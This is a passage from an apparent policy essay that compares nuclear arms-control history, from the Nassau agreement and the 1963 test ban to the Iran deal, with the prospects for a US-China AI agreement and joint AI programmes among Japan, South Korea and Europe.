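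The Nassau arrangement still stands. According to *Britain deepens nuclear ties with France and Australia* (Allison, 2026), Britain has bought title to some Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, under the 1963 sales agreement as amended in 1982. The warhead is British. The United States could not stop a British submarine at sea from firing, but if it ended the agreement, Britain would in time run out of serviceable missiles.

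A *latent capability* is one that a country could complete but has not. Japan has reactors, a space-rocket industry and about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of which it keeps in Britain and France. A secret study for Sato's government in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could make a bomb but would lose more diplomatically than it gained. West Germany had reactors and good engineers, and from 1970 it shared uranium enrichment technology with Britain and the Netherlands. A latent capability breaks no treaty and costs little, but it protects nobody until the country completes it, and that takes months or years, during which others can intervene.

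### China after 1959

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to give China a prototype atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders wrote to Beijing that they would withhold both for the time being. Soviet, American and British diplomats had been negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva since the previous autumn, and the Soviet leaders argued that the talks might fail if Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a bomb. Khrushchev visited Eisenhower that September, and in the summer of 1960 he called home the Soviet advisers working in China. Chinese scientists continued the project, code-named it 596 after the year and month of the letter, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964.

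In August 1963 the Chinese government made public the Soviet refusal to give it a bomb. It said there had been no sign of a test ban when the refusal came in June 1959, and it called the refusal a present for Eisenhower. This exaggerates a little, since the Geneva talks were already eight months old, but China was probably right that the talks were not the whole reason. The test ban may have been the most respectable excuse available. In August 1958 Mao Zedong had begun shelling islands held by Taiwan, which put Khrushchev at risk of a war with the United States over China's quarrel. Snyder calls this risk entrapment, and a protector who fears it has good reason not to hand over a bomb.

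The Chinese programme predated the refusal. Mao had decided to build a bomb in January 1955, when relations with Moscow were good, and by 1959 Soviet engineers had supplied a research reactor and much of the equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Without the refusal, China might have ended up in something like Britain's position, with its own weapons and a partner's designs and spare parts. Instead, its programme answered to no other country. The Soviet government gave up its influence over Chinese weapons to protect negotiations on a treaty that took another four years to conclude.

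### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty in Moscow in July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The three governments had already set off several hundred explosions between them. France and China wanted hydrogen bombs and had not yet tested one, so the same rule would have hindered them far more.

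Kennedy hoped that the treaty would help limit China's nuclear programme. On 15 July he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, although talks in Moscow that month between the Chinese and Soviet parties failed to settle their quarrel. Kennedy also offered de Gaulle technical help if France would sign. De Gaulle declined, and the Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud.

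France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Any party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, but none did. The United States and the Soviet Union were so far ahead that no French or Chinese test altered the balance between them. An outsider's programme can still raise the risk of war, even if the treaty holds. In 1964 American officials studied an attack on the Chinese nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about joint action. The Soviet side showed no interest, and President Johnson decided against attacking.

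### Counting British and French missiles

Later treaties limited the number of weapons, which raised the question of whether to count British and French weapons with the American ones. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I), which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze the two countries' missile submarine forces for five years. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, read out a statement that counted up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. If the allies went above that, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build as many more. The remaining nine submarines and 144 launchers match four British and five French boats with 16 missiles each. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that his government did not accept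 the Soviet reasoning. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing, and the two governments signed without settling the disagreement.

Neither statement was part of the agreement, and the allies never built enough submarines to test them. The statements let both governments sign without settling the matter, an approach that would have failed only if Britain or France had expanded its submarine fleet quickly.

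The issue came back in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the combined total of Britain (64) and France (98), if the United States deployed none. From Moscow's point of view this was reasonable, because a French missile would do as much damage as an American one. London and Paris replied that their forces were a last resort for their own defence and that the United States had no authority to bargain over them. Reagan's negotiators also refused, since the offer would have left the Soviet Union with 162 missiles and the United States with none.

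The dispute was one of several reasons President Mitterrand, a Socialist, went to the West German parliament in January 1983 and urged it to accept the American missiles, against the wishes of many West German Social Democrats. He reasoned that if NATO held firm on its deployment, Soviet negotiators would have less chance of trading it against French weapons. At Reykjavik Gorbachev dropped the demand to count the British and French forces, and the INF Treaty omits them.

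SALT II had left it to American discretion whether to transfer long-range weapons to other countries. In 1991 START I barred such transfers by either side but exempted existing patterns of cooperation, so Britain's Trident purchase could go ahead without a special ruling.

All of this was easy to tolerate while the superpowers' arsenals were enormous. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had roughly 40,000 warheads, and Britain and France together had about 2 per cent as many. New START, the last arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. At the last public count, Britain had 225 warheads and France 290 or so, which together equal about a third of that limit, although this compares whole stockpiles with deployed warheads only. The lower the limit, the harder it is for the parties to ignore the outsiders. This may also help explain why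 Thatcher reacted so strongly to Reagan's offer at Reykjavik, since she could hardly have gone on buying Trident if there were no American long-range missiles left.

### How West Germany lost its option

Britain, France and China kept their programmes, but the United States worked hard to prevent a West German one. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer became interested in one in 1956, after reports that Washington planned to cut its forces in Europe. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany, France and Italy agreed to develop modern weapons together, and their defence ministers discussed paying jointly for an enrichment plant in France. De Gaulle ended the arrangement when he returned to power in June 1958, because he wanted a French bomb.

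Gerzhoy (2015) argues that an ally in real danger will always have some doubt about its protector, and so a reason to want its own nuclear weapons, however many promises it has. Many scholars assume instead that a nuclear power's guarantee makes an ally content to go without the bomb. Gerzhoy attributes allies' restraint to what he calls alliance coercion, in which the protector threatens to withdraw its forces or its promise, and offers to keep protecting the ally if it gives up the weapon. The threat works on an ally that depends heavily on the protector for its defence and cannot replace it. West Germany fitted this description better than almost any other ally, with Soviet divisions across the border and American ones on its own soil. On Gerzhoy's evidence, its leaders still wanted a nuclear option through most of the 1960s, under full American protection, and gave way when Washington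 made that protection conditional.

Other explanations can account for part of this. West Germany had already renounced making nuclear weapons, and in 1957 eighteen of its leading physicists publicly refused to work on them. Brandt, who signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty within weeks of taking office, wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and probably needed little pushing. American negotiators had also addressed several West German objections in their written interpretations of the treaty. Coercion better explains why chancellors who wanted to keep the nuclear option open in the early 1960s could not act on it than why Brandt was willing to give it up.

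If Gerzhoy is right, the more an ally needs a programme, the less free it is to build one. West Germany had more reason than France to fear abandonment, which also made it easier to threaten. De Gaulle could take more risks because American troops defending West Germany would also defend France, whatever he did.

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

New START expired in February 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 70 minutes in Shenzhen. Trump had wanted to discuss reducing nuclear weapons, but the results were much narrower (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, Japan Today). The three leaders want to reform the United Nations, refine more fossil fuels and curb the International Criminal Court, which seeks Putin's arrest. In their "peace declaration", they also promise dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the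 spread of nuclear weapons. Trump said after the meeting that a deal to limit nuclear weapons would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it (The Straits Times, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*, 2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal talks, bilateral or trilateral (Kommersant, 20 November 2026).

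Chinese officials have long argued that their arsenal is too small to belong in such talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Britain and France made a similar argument in 1983, but it is weaker coming from China, whose arsenal is larger than theirs combined and still growing.

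American allies were nervous before the summit. European leaders discussed it behind closed doors in Dublin, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then said publicly that Europe's message to Washington was "No surprises, please". Some allied diplomats spoke of "Yalta II", after the 1945 conference that helped to shape post-war Europe. Japanese officials privately told their American counterparts that they worried about the message on Taiwan. Ravid (2026), in *U.S. allies on edge as Trump heads to summit*, also reported that American officials played down the summit and that European leaders did not quite believe them. Within hours of the talks, Trump called in to a meeting of European leaders in Berlin and told them that he had discussed peace in Ukraine with Xi and Putin.

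On the morning of the meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, dismissed it, saying that the three leaders agreed on nothing and that nothing would come of it, in the RTL interview *Ils ne s'entendent sur rien* (2026) ("They agree on nothing"). On nuclear weapons, he has been right so far. The political scientist Bertrand Badie took the meeting more seriously, as a symptom of Europe's deeper marginalisation, in RTL's *Une diplomatie de la communication et de l'affichage* (2026). In London, Jonathan Eyal of the defence think tank RUSI was most struck by the attack on international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

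The British government had set out a joint position with France nine days earlier. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026), the two governments say that any adversary threatening the vital interests of either country should expect to face the nuclear forces of both. They want to keep talking to the other nuclear states through the P5 Process, a forum of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France began coordinating in September. Shenzhen was in effect a meeting of the five without Britain and France.

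Under the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces while each keeps its own decision to fire. In October, British Typhoon jets joined French Rafales to simulate a nuclear strike in the two countries' first joint nuclear exercise. France's armed forces ministry said that having independent forces "does not preclude coordination" (The News International's *UK, France hold first-ever joint nuclear exercise amid Russia tensions* (2026)). Two Chinese commentators writing for the Chinese army's website saw the exercise as a landmark that had moved the cooperation beyond "paper commitments" (China Military Online's *First-ever UK-France joint nuclear exercise reflects Europe's security anxiety* (2026)).

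Closer cooperation makes it harder for London and Paris to claim that their arsenals are purely national, and Russian politicians have noticed. On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a senator and former ambassador to France, called the demand to count British and French warheads correct and fair, because any future reductions should start from the total of Western weapons (Vesti, 4 December 2026). He said the two arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. In fact, the British and French arsenals shrank for most of the period since the Cold War, though Britain raised its ceiling in 2021. Russia has also asked Britain to stop covering the rest of Europe with its deterrent as one of its conditions for peace in Ukraine, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *Russia demands Britain stop shielding the rest of Europe* (Mukhina, 2026). So an independent force gives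 other governments one more thing they may try to bargain over without its owner.

AI was also a side issue at the summit. A week beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported that the US, China and Russia were discussing a joint promise to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). Such a promise would require no concession from Britain and France, since both committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions.

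### What middle powers can afford

Nobody outside the United States and China builds the best AI models in 2026, mainly for lack of money. *Middle power AI agency*, a September 2026 paper from the American think tank Brookings, puts private AI investment in the United States at almost $286 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings this year, much of it for AI. On 30 July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres, with up to 10 billion euros of public money and at least 20 billion of private money to follow. At their planned rate, the five American companies spend as much as the whole European programme in about 18 days.

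*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) forecast that training runs would soon cost billions of dollars each, and then tens of billions. A run in 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, acknowledged that the forecast depended on scale remaining the main source of progress. He also acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken it, and algorithms have improved a great deal since.

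Japan's Noetra project, which plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, gives a rough idea of how much computing power a middle power can now buy. If each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a cautious guess, the cluster would do about 1.4 × 10²⁰ a second. Used for nothing else, it could do roughly 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is about ten times the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny in September 2024, when Belfield was writing. The threshold was then 10²⁶ operations, more than any developer had yet used.

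A country could obtain enough compute for one large training run. But leading companies need far more compute for the experiments that precede a run and for serving hundreds of millions of users, and they need researchers who have trained large models before. They repeat this process every few months, so a country that matched the best model once would fall behind again within a year.

### The main programmes

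Noetra's investors include Sony, SoftBank, Honda and the bank MUFG, among 44 companies and organisations in total. It is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care rather than chatbots. In its published plan, it aims to have a model that handles many kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one built for robots around 2030.

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to several groups of companies and makes them compete. The South Korean government reports that the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. In 2025 the list had 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. Brookings considers the Korean models inferior to the best but impressive for their cost.

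Europe's strongest AI company is France's Mistral, which still trains models but increasingly also rents out computing power and hosts other companies' models. It relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and business. The EU's AI gigafactories should start running around mid-2028, and member states are still competing to host them. The British government has planned a large expansion of public computing power, but it has stood out more for testing other developers' models than for building its own.

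All of these are in roughly Britain's position after Nassau. If the United States stopped selling chips tomorrow, those already in Japan would keep working, but they would age within a few years and Noetra could not replace them with anything as good. An ally that only rents access over the internet is worse off, as ENISA discovered in June when its access stopped overnight. No ally is in France's position. Japan and South Korea are trying to improve their own chip manufacturing, but Brookings does not think this would close the gap at the frontier.

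### A joint programme without the United States

Since no single middle power can afford a complete programme, several people have proposed that allies build together. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies merge the largest training runs into one US-led public-private project under tight security, which allies would join to get access to chips. He expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or by the large technology companies. By 2026 the obvious difficulty was that the United States had just cut off its allies' access to two models.

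Brookings proposes a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea, which would begin with Noetra's existing work and admit others later. Each would bring something the others lack. Japan has robotics and decades of factory data, South Korea makes memory chips and has competitive models, and Europe has money and a very large market. Members would get access to shared computing power and intellectual property in proportion to what they put in. Big spending decisions would need a supermajority, so that no one country could dominate or block them. Members could still make their own deals with American or Chinese companies.

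Brookings wants this coalition to preserve the ability to choose, and does not expect it to become self-sufficient or match the best American models. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where a regulator may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings says members should use American or Chinese models where they can adapt them cheaply and safely. It advises against competing with China on price or scale, since more than half of the world's new industrial robots went to China in 2024.

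Even this modest version would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and European and national funds would probably provide tens of billions. Brookings hopes government purchasing can cover part of the gap. EU public bodies buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products would bring in 20 billion euros a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. The paper contrasts Airbus, which had launch orders and one company responsible for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no competitor to the American firms.

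The nuclear project of 1957–58 is a less encouraging precedent. It collapsed because France, the partner closest to success, decided it would do better alone. The rules Brookings suggests would stop a departing member from taking shared assets, but the leading member could still decide to leave.

The United States is also likely to react. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell 35 governments that signing up to Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft was aimed mainly at China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but it did not name China, and its wording could also cover a coalition of Japan, Korea and Europe. It is unclear whether the letter was sent. Brookings also expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or use defence ties to discourage members.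 This would resemble the coercion Gerzhoy describes, with chips in place of troops. The coalition supplies things the United States needs, such as chip-making machines and memory. Brookings advises against using them as a threat, whereas the Forethought plan depends on allies having something to threaten with.

The strongest objection to the Brookings plan is that it may protect the wrong thing. If general-purpose models keep improving at the present pace, the company with the best one may soon be able to design better factory robots than Noetra can. The plan is also slow, and the United States and China could conclude a large deal well before the first gigafactory opens.

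### Do national programmes undermine a deal?

There is currently no deal for independent national programmes to undermine. In a speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*. If he or a successor agreed to limits, though, Chinese negotiators might well count Japanese, Korean and European projects toward the American total, as Soviet negotiators did with British and French missiles. The allies use American chips, belong to American alliances and could share what they learn, so Beijing would see a loophole in any limit that bound American companies but not their Japanese partners.

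The argument for small national programmes is that they reassure allies without threatening anyone. An ally with something to fall back on loses less if its protector lets it down, so it has less reason to obstruct the protector's agreements. SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I all went ahead with British and French forces outside them, and the test ban survived while two countries outside it were testing. The evidence that such programmes reassure allies is more mixed. Britain and France supported the INF Treaty in the end, but both resisted when Reagan offered to go much further, because they had forces of their own to protect. National programmes seem to make allies more willing to accept a modest agreement but more likely to resist an ambitious one.

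Size matters in the same way for AI. If the two powers agreed not to train a model with more than, say, 10²⁹ operations, a Japanese run of 10²⁷ would hardly concern them. If the limit were 10²⁶, Noetra could exceed it with one season's work, and the two governments would have to bring Japan into the deal or give up the limit.

A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, but a small AI programme cannot do the same. Britain has less than a twentieth as many warheads as Russia, and that is enough because Russian leaders know a single submarine could destroy several cities. The European gigafactories amount to about a twentieth of one year of American AI spending, and the fifth-best AI model does not deter the owner of the best one. Such a model is still useful for running hospitals and defending networks. But while a warhead that worked in 1990 was still as strong a deterrent in 2000,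 an AI model loses value as the leading models improve.

The comparison also fails in the other direction, which weakens the claim that small programmes threaten nobody. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if ten better models existed, and a thief could copy it in an afternoon, which is impossible with a submarine. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which should keep out criminal gangs. A middle power with a twentieth of the budget may find that standard harder to reach than the Americans do. If a US-China deal covered biological weapons or hacking, the two governments would have reason to worry about how well an ally guards its models, however small its programme.

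## When outsiders can upset a deal

A country outside a deal can upset it by building a national AI programme, but there are cheaper ways. A deal has *stability* when neither the parties nor outsiders stand to gain enough from upsetting it to make that worthwhile. A party keeps to a deal as long as it expects to do better inside it than outside, and an outsider can change that expectation in several ways.

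In *breakout*, a state outside the limits, or one leaving them, overtakes the states that keep them, so staying in the deal puts them at a disadvantage. *Circumvention* makes cheating easy, because a party can evade the limits through a third party, for example by renting computing power in a country the deal does not cover. In *political spoiling*, an outsider tries to make a party quit by lobbying its legislature, backing its opposition or publishing something embarrassing. A spoiler does not need the capabilities the deal limits, only access to one party's politics, and allies usually have better access than adversaries do.

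### Why rivals police outsiders together

Scholars used to see the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) presents a game-theoretic model in which each account depends on the other.

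Most countries that could build a bomb would rather live in a world with few nuclear states than in one with many. They fear abstaining while a neighbour builds a bomb, so they will abstain if they expect somebody to stop the neighbour. A few countries want the bomb whatever the others do, and only coercion will stop them. A superpower can coerce only a few countries, because coercion uses up money, influence and sometimes an ally's goodwill. Voluntary restraint keeps the number that need coercing small, and enforcement against those few makes it safe for the others to abstain.

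Neither superpower could have done this alone. If the United States had punished its clients for seeking the bomb while the Soviet Union helped its own clients get one, the United States would have borne the whole burden and lost ground to its rival. Each therefore had to restrain its own clients and refuse to help states the other had cast out. According to one reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments reached the understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made it at the expense of certain states.

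The superpowers could have done this in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting chosen clients have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that trouble with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. They cite archival records of the two governments responding to suspicious nuclear activity, pressing other states to accept the treaty, and withholding help and reassurance from states that wanted a bomb. They also compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and it supports the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

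Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, agrees that the superpowers colluded but disputes the reason given. He thinks they did so because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which made both governments want a settled Europe, and because Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb far more than a Chinese one. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test.

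Kennedy's 1963 approach to Khrushchev about the Chinese programme fits either version, because Khrushchev was not ready to collude against China. If Nuti is right, though, two rivals will police only the outsiders they both fear. For AI, those might be criminal groups and small states with a strong model, but probably not Britain. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks whether China would be as willing to collude as the Soviet Union was, and leaves the question open. The signs on nuclear weapons are poor. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation the treaty rested on.

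### Who gets the common rules and who gets a private deal

Coe and Vaynman explain why two powers enforce a rule jointly. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), Verdier assumes that the powers cooperate and asks how they should treat each country they want to bind.

His model begins with two rival neighbours. Let *z* be the strength of their rivalry and *c* the cost of building a bomb. If neither builds one, each scores 0. If both do, neither gains an advantage and each scores −*c*. If only one builds, it scores *z* − *c* and the other scores −*z*. Whenever *z* is larger than *c*, each does better by building, whatever the other does.

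The nuclear powers can offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten punishments *d* for staying out and *s* for joining and then cheating. Inspectors miss cheating with probability *q*. A country will join if *a* is at least *z* − *c* − *d*, and will keep its word if *a* is at least (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*.

Suppose *z* is 10, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2, and inspectors miss one cheat in four. The reward and the punishment for cheating must then each be at least 4. If the powers raise the punishment for staying out from 2 to 5, they can cut the reward to 1, but they must raise the punishment for cheating to 7. This is because a country that joined under threat and for little reward has more reason to cheat. Similarly, a government threatened into accepting a compute limit is more likely to ignore people getting around it.

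A single treaty offers every country the same terms, so the reward has to satisfy the most reluctant member and the others are overpaid. Separate deals pay each country only what it needs, but each one has to be negotiated. Suppose each negotiation costs 2. If three countries need rewards of 1, 2 and 3, one treaty costs 11 (three rewards of 3 plus one negotiation) and separate deals cost 12 (rewards totalling 6 plus three negotiations). If five countries need rewards of 1 to 5, the treaty costs 27 and separate deals cost 25. The cheapest policy is therefore a modest treaty for every country that will accept it, additional private deals for those that need more, and only punishment for those that would cost more to win over than they are worth.

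The history matches this fairly well. Mexico and Morocco ratified quickly on the common terms. The United States stopped South Korea from buying a French plant for separating plutonium by threatening to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor and promising to keep American troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed.

Verdier also tested the argument against the dates on which up to 157 countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one, while a superpower's promise of defence made ratification 71 per cent more likely. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were an exception and were slower to join. Verdier has no real explanation for this. The model also gives each country a single rival and treats the nuclear powers as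 one actor.

The result most relevant to AI is about suppliers. After India's test, the countries that exported nuclear equipment formed a group to control what they sold. It soon split between the United States, Canada and Australia, which held most of the uranium, and France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, which wanted to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for customers. The group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after, and Iraq, a member, hid a weapons programme that employed seven thousand people. The split was not the only cause, since other things also changed in those years, including relations between the superpowers. But the countries that split the group were middle powers with something to sell, as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in AI.

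### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Germany, whose navy the Treaty of Versailles already restricted, was not a party, and neither was Soviet Russia.

In London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy would not accept those sections. Because this left Britain's two nearest naval rivals free to build, the negotiators added what became known as the *escalator clause*. Under Article 21, a party that thought new building by an outsider had materially affected its security could increase its own tonnage. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportional increases, which kept the ratio between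 the three fixed. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap.

Germany came closest to a breakout by an outsider. In 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, the first of three ships that officially kept to the 10,000 tons Versailles allowed but carried 11-inch guns. They could outgun any cruiser and outrun most battleships. The German navy offered to stop building them if the Washington powers let Germany into their treaty with an allowance of 125,000 tons. British and American officials were inclined to make concessions, but France refused to reopen Versailles. France then laid down a fast battleship in response, and Italy responded to France with two larger ones. Exclusion explains a good deal of this buildup, because Germany had offered to stop building the ships in return for joining the treaty.

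The naval limits collapsed because Japan, a party to them, left. Japan had taken part in the negotiations since 1921 but resented its smaller share, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving. The limits lapsed two years later. Japan then secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice what the treaties had permitted. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used an escalator clause in a later treaty to raise the limit on a single battleship to 45,000 tons. They were guessing, since Japan had refused to tell them what it was building. An escalator clause works only if the parties can see what the outsider is doing.

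### The war that Doha left out

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha. American and allied troops would leave Afghanistan within 14 months, and the Taliban would stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. The Afghan government, which those troops were defending, had no part in the negotiations.

After the United States and the Taliban signed their deal, no American died in combat in Afghanistan until August 2021. Meanwhile, the Taliban stepped up their attacks on Afghan government forces, which the deal did not forbid. The Taliban evaded no written limit, so this was not strictly circumvention, but it had the same effect of shifting violence from a party to the deal onto an outsider. An AI deal could go wrong in a similar way. If Washington and Beijing agreed only not to use hacking models on each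 other's power grids, Japan's grid would be no safer and possibly less safe.

The Afghan government, which was not party to the deal, could also delay it. The agreement provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners by 10 March, but they were in Afghan government custody, and President Ashraf Ghani said the day after the signing that he had made no such commitment. He released them in batches, the last after a national assembly approved it in August. Talks between the Afghan sides, due to start in March, began on 12 September. The American negotiators had promised a release that was up to the Afghan government. The United States avoided this problem in 1987 by signing a separate agreement with the governments hosting its missile bases.

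Kabul fell on 15 August 2021. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged that the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse was the US decision to withdraw troops and contractors, made at Doha and confirmed by President Biden. Being shut out of the talks surely hurt the Afghan government's standing, but the American troops would have left even if it had taken part. The Taliban had also refused for years to negotiate with a government they called a puppet, so insisting on including it might well have prevented any agreement.

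### The campaign against the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below weapons grade, and admit inspectors. Israel and the Gulf monarchies, the states nearest to Iranian missiles, took no part in the negotiations, and American officials had held secret talks with Iran in Oman before telling them.

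The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued against the Iran nuclear deal before the US Congress in March 2015, four months before negotiators finished it. Allied leaders rarely attack a president's policy in Washington, and this attempt failed. In September, opponents in the Senate won 58 votes, two short of the number needed to force a final vote on a resolution of disapproval. President Barack Obama had meanwhile invited the Gulf rulers to Camp David and promised to help them against outside attack. That guarantee earned the deal cautious public support from their foreign ministers.

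Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Eight days earlier, Netanyahu had presented files on television that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, and said they proved that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain welcomed the withdrawal. But Trump had promised during the 2016 election to scrap the deal, and no treaty prevented him from leaving, because Obama had never submitted one to the Senate. The allies' campaign against the deal probably gave Trump arguments and encouragement more than it changed his decision.

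Exclusion explains the Gulf states' opposition better than Israel's. The Gulf states wanted the Iran nuclear talks to cover missiles and armed groups in the region, and a seat might at least have got those issues discussed. Netanyahu objected to Iran enriching uranium at all, which Iran would not give up, so an Israeli seat would more likely have ended the talks than improved them. Britain, France and Germany supported the deal and were full parties to it, but they could not keep the United States in. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021, so it is not obvious that the deal's opponents gained from the US withdrawal.

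The September 2026 statements on AI are no harder to abandon than the Iran deal was. Taiwan and Japan both have supporters in Congress, and they could campaign against a limit based on similar statements, as opponents of the Iran deal did.

### Who holds the chips

Outsiders need computing power to break out of an AI deal, and there is little of it outside the two negotiating countries. The United States and China house 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). In March 2025, a survey by Epoch AI found about 75 per cent of the capacity in its sample in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although the sample covered only a modest part of the world's total.

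The capacity to make more compute is spread differently. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A subsidiary in California makes their light sources, which helps the American government control where the machines go. China has never received one. Taiwan's TSMC uses the machines to make most of the world's leading chips, including those that Nvidia designs in the United States, and Samsung and Intel are some way behind. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals.

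The allies could not exceed a US-China cap for long by themselves, but they could supply or withhold the hardware that developers under the cap need. If they stopped selling memory or finished chips, American developers would be affected within months. A ban on selling lithography machines would take years to have much effect, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they had. Neither measure would shut down data centres that are already running.

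### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has been organising these suppliers for a year. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025 with the Japanese ambassador and others, as a photograph in The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* shows. The declaration's members want to depend less on China for chips, critical minerals and AI models. Chatham House counted 14 partners in May 2026, and the number reached 24 in June.

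In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They will set up working groups on AI policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The signatories promise to do more to protect AI technology that would give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage if it were stolen or illegally transferred. Helberg called the security of the technology and its infrastructure a shared responsibility, according to 박's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* ("US signs pact with allies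 to protect AI supply chains and check China") (2026).

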